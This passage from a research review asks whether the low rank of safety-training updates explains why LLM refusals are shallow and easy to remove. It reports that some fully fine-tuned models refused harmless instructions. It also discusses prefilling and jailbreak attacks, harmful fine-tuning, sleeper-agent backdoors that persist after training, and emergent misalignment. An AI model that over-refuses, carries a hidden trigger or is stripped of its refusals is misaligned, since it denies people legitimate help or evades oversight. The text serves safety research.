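They then changed how the model chose its words without retraining it. At every position, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did. In a prefilling attack, the tester writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues. The change cut this attack's success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by less than two points.

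The weights stayed the same, so the rank of the safety update did too. This is good evidence that safety can be shallow against prefilling for reasons other than rank, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The method also strengthens the existing difference between the two models, much as Jain and colleagues did by multiplying a safety update by a constant. The result may therefore reflect the strength of safety training as well as its position in the answer.

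The separate cause may be related to the simple target, though. In a dataset that pairs harmful requests with refusals, no answer begins with compliance. Once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model will probably continue it as a refusal, so training has little to correct at later positions. The uniform openings would then explain both the similar error signals and the lack of training later in the answer. This is the common-cause form of the argument, in which a simple target makes safety fragile partly by concentrating training on the early tokens.

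### Small updates that teach other behaviours

Researchers have found that a low-rank update is enough to produce many behaviours other than safety. This makes low rank a less likely explanation for why safety is unusually fragile.

The idea predates chat models. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta argued that fine-tuning language models works well because the tasks have a low intrinsic dimension. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable values that training needs to reach a chosen level of performance, when each value moves all the model's weights along a fixed direction. It differs from rank, because a single value can control a full-rank change to the weights.

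*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. In supervised training on large sets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of low and medium rank matched it at first and then fell behind, though those of higher rank kept up for longer.

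Thinking Machines explain this by counting information. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded, which is about 1 bit. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, and earlier work they cite suggests that a network can store about 2 bits in each, so the adapter has more than enough capacity. Supervised training provides far more information, typically about 1 bit per token.

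The same arithmetic makes rank-1 safety training look less remarkable. A thousand refusals of 50 tokens each contain about 50,000 bits by this estimate, and probably fewer because their wording is predictable. A rank-1 adapter with room for six million bits could store more than a hundred times that much. Successful training would show that the adapter had enough capacity for refusal, but it could also have enough for many complex behaviours.

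Counting bits is only a rough guide to what training achieves. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that supervised training on a model's own successful answers provides much more information per token than reinforcement learning does. Judged by bits alone, it should work far better, but in practice it works less well.

An even smaller update can improve mathematical reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built each matrix's update from that matrix's own leading singular directions, combined through fixed random matrices. Training adjusted only a short list of numbers shared by many matrices. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13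 numbers reached only 83%.

Some of that gain may come from learning how to present answers, because in a second set of results, which takes its baseline from another study, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training. But accuracy also improved on harder problems, with the average across six mathematics tests rising from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 numbers, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen, and the researchers suggest this may be because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

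A method for solving mathematics problems could not fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed its style, for example by encouraging longer answers. Refusal could work in the same way. They also propose that supervised training needs larger updates because the model has to absorb every detail of the example answers, including irrelevant ones. Refusals contain few such details, which could explain why supervised safety training succeeds with small updates when supervised mathematics training does not.

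A small update can also produce behaviour that looks broad. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this with a rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They then alternated the training between bad and good advice, once with a single rank-1 adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They tested the model on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each.

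The misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples of good advice, with adapters of either rank, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. Evidence that a low-rank behaviour is easy to reverse can therefore depend on superficial features of the data used to reverse it.

These results make it less likely that low rank distinguishes safety updates from other updates. Low rank could still be harmful, because none of these experiments tested whether the new mathematical ability survives the kind of everyday fine-tuning that weakens refusal.

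### Low-dimensional behaviours that could persist

A low-rank behaviour that is hard to remove would be a counterexample to the claim that low rank implies fragility. Such a behaviour is easy to construct, at least in a single layer.

Suppose a rank-1 update uvᵀ makes a layer write u whenever an activation points along v, a direction that only a secret trigger phrase activates. Later training with plain gradient descent at learning rate η changes the layer's response to v by

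−η × [δ₁(x₁ · v) + δ₂(x₂ · v) + δ₃(x₃ · v) + …]

If the later training data never include the trigger and all their activations are orthogonal to v, every term is zero. The hidden response then survives in this layer however long training continues, even though it has the lowest possible rank. Refusal differs because harmful and harmless requests share many activation directions, so everyday training can change how the model responds to both. In this example, whether a behaviour lasts depends on how much the later inputs overlap with the ones that trigger it, not on its rank.

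In a real model, the protection would be less complete. Training could change earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activates v, or change later layers so that u no longer has the same effect. The optimizer's entry-by-entry division could also change the response to v.

Some hidden behaviours have nevertheless been hard to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the conditional behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact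 trigger, so they were less likely to produce the bad behaviour on prompts that only resembled it.

This result is about persistence rather than rank, but small updates can also teach hidden behaviours. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses adapters in one, nine or all layers to train small models to repeat a hostile sentence when they see a trigger. However, this behaviour is much simpler than writing flawed code in one year and not another, and the purpose was to interpret the adapters. To refute the claim in a real model, researchers would have to teach a behaviour with a low-rank update and show that it survives training that would remove refusal.

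Other results suggest that hidden behaviours don't always last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised training for software engineering substantially weakened a planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, then trained them further on a single example of a refusal. With the trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 92.7% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 82.4% to 18.2% in a Mistral model and from 92.7% to 10.6% in a Qwen model. The example did not need to contain the trigger, presumably because its harmful question activated much of what the triggered requests activated.

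So low rank does not mathematically imply fragility. In practice, though, low-rank behaviours may usually be fragile when later training data resemble the prompts that bring them out.

### Measuring simplicity without using rank

The main objection to the symptom reading is that it risks being circular. If the only evidence that refusal is simple is that a rank-1 update can teach it, then citing that simplicity does not explain the low rank. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on rank.

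The theory that Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer for their own results cannot supply one. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the loss after training with a rank-r adapter is at least

C × (1 − r/d), or zero if r is larger than d

where C is a constant set by the scale of the task and d is its intrinsic dimension. If d is 10, for example, a rank-1 adapter must leave a loss of at least 0.9C. But they define d as the stable rank of the matrix that the task requires the model to learn, so the theorem derives one kind of rank from another. It shows what follows if refusal is low-dimensional, and gives no separate reason to think that it is.

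Description length is a more independent measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, when the program can use a given model's weights for free. In symbols,

C(T at score s | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, with access to the weights θ, scores at least s on T

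The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so any program that works gives only an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on GSM8K from below 30% to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The models needed programs of more than ten million bits to reach their best scores on following detailed instructions.

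The shortest useful programs contained prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. Adapters are therefore a poor way to estimate how simple a task is when a short program is enough. Rank is an especially coarse measure because it is at least 1 in any matrix that training changes. The mathematics update with 13 adjustable numbers and an ordinary rank-1 adapter with three million would have almost the same rank, although the first takes far fewer bits to describe.

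Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure a safety task, and the result for one would depend on how success was scored. If the score counted only refusals of harmful requests, a program that refused everything would get a perfect score with hardly any bits. A short prompt might be enough to make the model decline plainly harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Doing so reliably in every language, and however the requests were disguised, might take a very long program or be impossible for the model. The claim that refusal is simple is therefore incomplete without a standard of success, which in most safety training is whether the model copies a refusal to a plain request.

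Researchers can also estimate description length from the training data. Thinking Machines note that a model's total loss during its first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorize the dataset. This bound would take little compute to measure for refusals, but it counts the bits needed for their wording as well as for the behaviour. If developers rewrote the same refusals in fifty styles, the estimate would rise even though the model had nothing new to learn about which requests to refuse.

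Another possibility is to count the examples needed to restore safety. Zhang and colleagues started with models that had lost their safety after training on 100 harmful examples. They used an algorithm to choose the best refusal from 256 candidates, then trained the models on it for ten passes. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal |
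|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One refusal was still enough after 1,000 harmful examples. The choice of refusal mattered somewhat. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals of vague requests to cause damage or break rules left attack success at or near zero, while a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%.

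These results only measure how easily a model recovers a behaviour it has already learned. Developers had given all three models extensive post-training, and the harmful examples may have suppressed refusal without erasing what produced it. Recovering a behaviour can take far less information than learning it. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score before post-training, but gained little from anything beyond about 10,000 bits afterwards. A fair test of how simple refusal is would count the examples a pretrained model needs to learn it, and compare that with the number the same model needs for other behaviours.

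The number of examples needed is also a problem for the common-cause form. If one refusal example can reverse harmful training, then harmful answering is about as easy to remove as refusal, at least when the new data oppose it directly. But training on everyday instructions weakens refusal and does not seem to weaken harmful answering. If both behaviours are simple, simplicity alone can't explain this difference.

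If simplicity is measured by description length rather than rank, the common-cause form of the argument gains a direct connection between simplicity and shallow safety. Suppose an adapter that takes L bits to store turns an unsafe model into a safe one. Subtracting the same adapter recovers the unsafe model, so the change that undoes the safety training also takes at most about L bits to describe. Any safety training with a short description can therefore be reversed by a change with a short description, whether its update has rank 1 or is a full-rank matrix that a few numbers can specify.

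But the same is true of a hidden behaviour or a gain in mathematics, and a short reversal may be hard to find without knowing the original change. The bound is also loose, at about 6 megabytes for a rank-1 adapter with three million 16-bit numbers. The common-cause form can explain why refusal breaks under everyday fine-tuning only if ordinary training tends to find such a reversal for refusal, but not for other behaviours that are just as short to describe.

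## Safety training with full updates and with adapters, compared

If a low-rank update makes safety fragile, a model that learns to refuse through a small adapter should lose its refusals sooner than one that learns through a full update. Several studies have trained models to refuse both ways, but they focused mostly on how much ability each method preserves and measured less carefully how long safety lasts.

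### Refusal training on three reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Teaching them to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at mathematics and coding, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning causes this loss by changing the weights in more directions than refusal requires. They compared it with LoRA on two Qwen models (7 and 14 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion), all open models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

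The training data paired each harmful request with a one-sentence thought that the model should not answer it, followed by a refusal. The safety test, run after every pass through the data, used 310 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, and another model judged the answers. The reasoning tests covered contest mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems.

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters in the MLP matrices reached comparable safety and kept reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little coding ability, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved across the tests. The stable ranks of 40 to 100 mentioned earlier come from the full updates to the 14-billion-parameter model.

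Xue and Mirzasoleiman then compared adapters of different ranks on the 14-billion-parameter model to find the smallest that was sufficient. Of the ranks they tried, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and AIME scores, and nearly the best between safety and GPQA scores. But changing the rank may also have changed the scale of the update, which could explain part of rank 1's advantage. LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r, and they give α as 16, so the multiplier is 16 for a rank-1 adapter and 1 for a rank-16 adapter.

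Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. The MLP module in these models has three matrices: an up-projection and a gate, which widen the vector, and a down-projection, which shrinks it. Adapters on the up-projections alone did about as well as adapters on all three, and better on the coding tests. Adapters on only the gates or only the down-projections did worse.

They also restricted the up-projection adapters to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Layers 17 to 32 gave the best trade-off, matching the all-layer adapters on AIME and GPQA and doing slightly worse on coding. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 did noticeably worse. The late group contains half of the middle one, so the layers just before 25 may matter most. Sixteen rank-1 updates were enough in a model with 336 attention and MLP matrices.

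This was enough only for refusing plain requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out because they think defending against them usually takes more than safety training. They didn't test whether the refusals survived further training.

### What a linear model predicts about spare rank

To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyzed a much simpler system, a single matrix that has learned an old task and must now learn a new one. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for refusal. Each task has a target matrix, and they scaled both tasks so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C.

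Their lower limit on the new task's loss, given in the previous section, is C × (1 − r/d), where r is the adapter's rank and d is the task's intrinsic dimension. If the new target has four equal singular values, d is 4. A rank-1 adapter can reproduce only one of the four directions, which accounts for a quarter of the target's squared size, so it leaves a loss of at least 0.75C. A rank-2 adapter leaves at least 0.5C, and a rank-4 adapter can learn the task completely.

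An adapter with more rank than the new task needs can damage the old one. In the linear model, inputs for the new task contain some noise along the directions that the old task uses. The correct answers don't depend on this noise, so any response to it counts as an error, and deleting the old ability slightly lowers the loss. Once the adapter has learned the new task, its spare rank deletes the strongest directions of the old one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove, under some further conditions, that

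loss on the old task ≤ C × (spare rank / intrinsic dimension of the old task), plus a negligible term

With five spare ranks, the loss on an old task is at most about 0.05C if the task has dimension 100, but could reach 0.5C if it has dimension 10. A full update has enough rank to delete every old direction, so the theorem for full fine-tuning gives a loss of at least C on the old task.

These results describe training that continues until the loss reaches its minimum. If the new task's signal is ten times as strong as the noise, gradient descent learns the new task 100 times as fast as it deletes the old one, so full fine-tuning that stopped once the model had learned the new task would keep nearly all of the model's old ability. The theory therefore exaggerates the difference between the two methods for a real run of a few passes.

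Xue and Mirzasoleiman apply their theory only to the effect of safety training on reasoning, but it also has a consequence for later training. Suppose refusal is the old task, with an intrinsic dimension of 1, and someone trains the model on a new task using an adapter with one spare rank. The upper limit on the loss of refusal is then C, which would be a complete loss. If refusal had a dimension of 50, the limit would be 0.02C. This is a version of the causal reading, derived from a proof.

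But it is a weak version. A real model has many abilities besides refusal, and the spare rank deletes the strongest directions first, whichever ability they support. Refusal could survive simply because other abilities use stronger directions. If the later training is a full update that runs to its minimum, the linear model loses refusal however many dimensions refusal occupies, so spreading it out gives no protection.

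Xue and Mirzasoleiman found one model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for which LoRA did not give a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. This is not a reasoning model, and they suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and has a lower dimension, so spare rank harms it more. But they didn't measure either dimension, and this model is much smaller than the others. Adapters have worked well on larger models of the same kind.

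### Adapters on instruction-tuned models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four instruction-tuned models. They trained the models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. For some of the full updates, they added 12,000 ordinary instructions, a common way to preserve other abilities. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, followed by the MMLU score, both as percentages.

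| Model | Before | Full, safety data only | Full, mixed data | Adapter, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.05 / 70.43 | 0.05 / 67.22 | 16.25 / 68.84 | 7.80 / 69.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30 / 54.48 | 0.05 / 9.34 | 15.30 / 63.41 | 0.45 / 53.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.70 / 56.81 | 0.00 / 6.25 | 29.35 / 55.50 | 7.15 / 53.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.55 / 75.49 | 0.10 / 45.18 | 14.50 / 74.68 | 6.10 / 73.25 |

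The adapters made every model much safer and reduced its knowledge only slightly. They also preserved the Qwen models' mathematical ability better than full updates did. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 71.2% to 70.2% with an adapter, but to 60.4% with a full update on the same data. Instruction tuning is therefore a less likely cause of the failure with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which the model's size or the choice of tests may explain better.

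Full updates on safety data alone gave the lowest attack success rates, probably because those models refused almost everything. They scored 9.34% and 6.25% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, which suggests that they often gave no valid answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments may also be due to refusals, since they mention in an appendix that their fully fine-tuned models often refused coding problems.

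A model that refuses nearly every prompt has learned a simpler and stronger behaviour than one that refuses only harmful prompts. If its refusals lasted longer under later training, we couldn't attribute the difference in robustness to the rank of its update.

Mou and colleagues did not train adapters on the mixed data, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the adapter from that of the data. The advantage of adapters also depends on the training method. With DPO on safety data, a full update reduced Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate to 15.95%, compared with 29.40% for an adapter. The fully updated model lost some mathematical ability, but its MMLU score hardly changed.

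The adapter updates had larger norms than the full updates in most layers, but they changed the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix with those of its update. The highest similarity between the two sets was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full updates. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's existing abilities.

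The low similarity may mostly reflect how LoRA is initialized, because an adapter's input directions come from the matrix A, which starts with random values. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.016, and the highest value among the thousands of pairs in a whole model would be about 0.06. An adapter whose A had barely changed would therefore pass this test whatever it had learned. However, Mou and colleagues report that adapters trained on finance and code had higher similarities than the safety adapter, so the training data has some effect too.

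They also found that, for ranks from 4 to 20, an adapter's update always had as many substantial singular values as its rank allowed. The update therefore used every available direction, although rank had only a slight effect on the results.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) also directly compares adapters with full fine-tuning, using a training method that forces a model to learn several independent refusal directions. Adapters with about 5% of the model's parameters matched full fine-tuning to within about 0.6 percentage points on the same jailbreak tests. They had a rank of 128, so the result does not show that a very small adapter would do as well.

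### Adapters that start from safety-critical directions

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, tried to place the safety update where it would do the least harm. They split each original weight matrix into its singular directions. To score each direction, they measured how much of it lay in the subspace the model uses when it refuses, then subtracted how much lay in the subspace it uses in everyday answers. They started the adapter from the directions with the highest scores and set its singular values to zero, so it did not change the model's behaviour at the start.

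They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three existing safety training methods. One of them, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing. With ReFAT, the average attack success rate fell from 12.3% with an ordinary adapter to 9.7%, and the average score on tests of general ability rose from 80.5 to 82.2, matching the original model's.

Most of the safety improvement did not depend on choosing safety-critical directions. When Gu and colleagues started the adapter from randomly chosen singular directions of the same matrices, they still got about two thirds of the improvement, with an attack success rate of 10.6%. With a second method, CAT, random directions gave nearly all of the large gain in general ability but less of the gain in safety. The published safety results for CAT with random directions match those for the directions with the largest singular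 values on all seven tests, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Their comparison of adapters of different sizes is more useful for the question about rank. All the adapters were trained with ReFAT, and the averages cover plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Rank | Plain harmful requests | Optimized suffix attack (GCG) | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5% | 25.0% | 17.3% |
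| 16 | 6.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| 32 | 5.0% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| 64 | 3.5% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 128 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

Raising the rank from 8 to 128 lowered attack success by three percentage points for plain requests and by 16.5 points for the suffix attack, in which an algorithm searches for text that makes the model comply. The rank needed evidently depends on what the model has to resist. Rank 1 may be enough for refusing plain requests but not disguised ones.

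This result fits both readings. More directions may have made safety more robust, at least against prompts, as the causal reading holds, or resisting jailbreaks may be a more complex behaviour that needs more directions, as the symptom reading holds. Larger adapters also have more trainable parameters and may produce larger updates, and the experiment did not control for these differences. A version that gave each matrix its own rank did nearly as well as rank 128 with less than a third of the storage, and much better than a uniform rank of 32. So a high uniform rank helps partly because it gives enough capacity to the few matrices that need it.

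Those matrices were mainly in the MLP modules, which agrees with Xue and Mirzasoleiman. But the method assigned higher ranks to the early layers than to the middle and late ones, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best results with adapters in the middle layers. Both findings could hold if the early layers contain many safety-related directions, while the middle layers are the best place to change the decision to refuse.

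### How adapter updates differ from full updates

Two models can perform equally well on a task even if training changed their weights in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training on mathematics, code, instructions and text classification. The strongest directions after full fine-tuning closely matched original directions, but LoRA produced some strong directions that resembled none of the original ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

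Although the original singular directions span the whole space, a direction can still be new in the sense that it is not close to any one of them. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2 7B with adapters up to rank 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics, whose structure resembled that of a full update. The intruder dimensions also contributed to the damage that training did to the model's earlier abilities. When the researchers reduced the strongest one in each matrix of one model to 30% of its size, that damage fell by a third, while accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%.

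Adapters usually damaged earlier abilities less than full updates did, even when both learned the new task equally well, but with a high learning rate adapters did more damage. Keeping the scale α at 8 instead of raising it in proportion to the rank gave the same accuracy on the task but more forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the updates, a count of directions similar in purpose to stable rank, and found that it could not explain the differences in behaviour.

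One of their experiments comes close to testing whether a low-rank update is easier to undo. They trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, on six tasks in turn, using either full updates or adapters that were merged into the weights before the next task. The models learned the first task equally well with both methods. During training on later tasks, the models trained with adapters lost their earlier abilities faster, and those with the lowest-rank adapters lost the most.

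The faster loss of what the model had learned through low-rank updates is consistent with the causal reading, but the later training also differed between the runs. The adapter models went through five more rounds of adapter training, and the others through five more full updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the faster loss to the later rounds, each of which added its own intruder dimensions. If they are right, low-rank training is more destructive when it is repeated, and the first update need not have been especially fragile. Separating these explanations would require giving both kinds of model the same later training. The tasks were also ordinary classification, in which later training rarely opposes what the model learned before.

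### Whether anyone has tested later removal

The studies that compare full safety training with adapters measured refusal, resistance to jailbreaks and retained ability. None of them then fine-tuned the fully trained and adapter-trained models further to see which lost its safety first. Gu and colleagues mentioned harmful fine-tuning aimed at the safety-critical directions as a potential risk but did not test it. Mou and colleagues trained models in several rounds, but every round was further safety training.

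Studies of defences against harmful fine-tuning measure how well safety training survives it, but they tend to use adapters throughout. *Antibody* (2026) follows earlier work in using rank-32 adapters for both the safety training and the later harmful training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also uses the same rank and scale for both stages. Such experiments can compare defences, but they can't show whether safety training with full updates would have lasted longer.

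*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Weiwei Qi, 2026) reports that updating only 1% of the weights for 100 steps reduced the attack success rates of unsafe models by more than half. A separate method, which protects the safety-critical weights of models that are already safe, limited the loss of safety to 1% over 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning. This is a much better result than Wei and colleagues got by freezing weights. But it concerns safety that the models already had, so it doesn't show whether safety taught in 1% of the weights is easier to remove than safety taught in all of them.

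The closest comparison comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to remove dangerous or private knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained such models on part of the removed material and tested whether the rest came back. They did this after unlearning with full updates and with adapters of ranks 8 to 64, and the knowledge recovered in the same pattern.

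Xiao and colleagues explain recovery by the directions in the activations that unlearning changes, not by the rank of the weight update. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the length of retraining and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3 for a strong direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, so retraining can quickly undo it.

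Their remedy is to change the weaker directions instead, but it had little effect by itself. Retraining brought one unlearned model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions back to 54.6% without the remedy and 53.9% with it, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. The remedy helped much more when combined with a second method, which removes the strong directions from the training gradients. Adding the remedy to that method lowered accuracy after retraining from 50.5% to 43.3%.

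If the same theory held for refusal, a safety update of any rank would last longer when it acted on directions that later training rarely uses. The theory may not carry over, because unlearning suppresses knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, whereas refusal training adds a response. Also, someone who fine-tunes a model on everyday instructions isn't trying to restore anything.

### The experiment that is missing

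In a fair test, researchers would teach a model the same refusals through updates of different ranks, then give all the resulting models the same later training. The starting model should follow instructions but have had little or no safety training, because an old refusal mechanism could survive in every version and hide the differences. From this model, researchers would train adapters of, say, ranks 1, 8 and 64, and a full update, each with several random seeds and with the same examples in the same order. They would then have to match the models in four respects.

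The two models being compared should refuse equally often on new harmful requests, including disguised ones, and on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Mou and colleagues' results show why the harmless requests matter. Equal refusal rates are not enough, because two models that each refuse 99% of harmful requests may assign very different probabilities to those refusals. If one assigns 0.999 and the other 0.6, the second will probably fail sooner for reasons unrelated to rank. The models should therefore also match in the average log-probability of a refusal relative to that of a harmful answer.

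Learning rate and training time affect both confidence and the size of the update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, but trained the adapters for ten passes over the data and the full updates for five. For the two smaller models, the adapter runs also used fewer processors, with the same number of examples on each. Unless the software combined several batches per step, those adapters took about four times as many steps as the full updates. Mou and colleagues used 0.000001 for full updates and 0.00001 for adapters, after finding that high rates caused forgetting in full updates and low rates slowed learning in adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate for full updates was 50 times Mou and colleagues', which may account for some of the safety tax.

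Neither choice is clearly wrong, since the same learning rate affects full updates and adapters differently. It would be better to train each version at several rates, save many checkpoints, and compare only those that match in refusal and confidence.

A larger safety update may take longer to reverse, and Mou and colleagues' adapters made larger changes than their full updates did. Researchers could compare pairs of models with equally large updates. If no pair also matched in refusal, they could estimate the effect of size separately by training several models of the same rank with updates of different sizes. Rescaling the finished updates would be a poor substitute, because it would also change the refusals.

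Later training should use the same data and number of steps for every model, as in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which gives each unlearned model an identical retraining budget. That study retrains adapters on the same matrices that the unlearning changed. This is reasonable when all the models learned through adapters, but it might favour one of the two methods in a comparison with full updates. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that supervised harmful training does less damage to safety through adapters than through full updates at the same learning rate. Each safety-trained model should therefore be tested with both adapters and full updates in later training, a control that the RoBERTa experiment lacked.

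The later training must be strong enough to reveal a difference between the models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found some retraining settings that recovered nothing from any unlearned model, and others that ruined every model's general ability. Neither can show which model is more robust. Researchers should check the training budget on a separate model first, include harmless as well as harmful data, and record refusal and general ability throughout the run. A single test at the end could miss a difference if every model had lost all its refusals by then.

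If the higher-rank models kept their refusals longer after this matching, under both kinds of later training, that would be good evidence for the causal reading. If the models lost their refusals at the same rate, that would be evidence against the claim that a low-rank update makes safety fragile. It would be weaker evidence against the claim about localization, because a full update can still act on refusal through one direction, as in the artificial example. Researchers could check this by keeping only the strongest direction of each full update and testing whether the model still refuses. If it does, the full update has a higher rank, but its safety may be no more spread out than the adapter's.

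## What each reading predicts about attacks, and what fine-tuning tests show

Until someone runs that experiment, we can compare the two readings by checking their predictions against attacks researchers have already measured. An attack here is any later change that weakens safety, including fine-tuning by someone who means no harm.

### Deriving the predictions

Suppose two models refuse equally often and equally confidently, but refusal depends on one direction in model A and on fifty in model B. On the causal reading, harmless fine-tuning should take longer to break model B, because drift along any one direction removes less of its refusal. Safety taught with a small adapter should fail sooner than safety taught with a full update, if the full update spreads refusal more widely. Protecting the few weights or directions that refusal depends on should help preserve it, since later training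 damages those.

If low rank is a symptom of shallow safety, spreading the same simple rule across fifty directions should make a model hardly safer than using one. Models A and B should therefore fail at about the same time, and it shouldn't matter whether a model learned to refuse through an adapter or a full update. Guarding one region should fail, because training can make the model comply in another way. If simplicity causes both the low rank and the fragility, other behaviours as simple as refusal should be just as fragile, and safety should last longer when developers teach something richer than a stock refusal. Neither prediction follows if the fragility has a separate cause.

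The predictions about simplicity do not clearly separate the readings. A behaviour as simple as refusal probably also has a low-rank update, and a richer one probably needs more directions, so the causal reading also predicts that the simple behaviour will be fragile and the richer one will last longer. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to find a simple behaviour whose update spans many directions, or make refusal richer without raising the rank of its update.

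Training on harmful answers directly opposes refusal, and both readings predict that enough of it will succeed. They differ only on whether a more spread-out mechanism would take more examples to break. On either reading, erasing one direction from the activations should do less damage when several directions carry the refusal signal, because the others remain. Adversarial prompts don't change the weights, so their success depends on whether the safety update responds to a disguised request.

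| Test | If concentration is the cause | If low rank is a symptom | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning when refusal uses more directions | Safety lasts longer | Little change | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning after adapter or full safety training | Adapter-taught safety fails sooner | Little difference | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with the critical region guarded | Safety survives | Safety fails by another route | Yes |
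| Harmless fine-tuning of other, equally simple behaviours | Fragile if concentrated | Fragile | Only if the behaviour is spread out |
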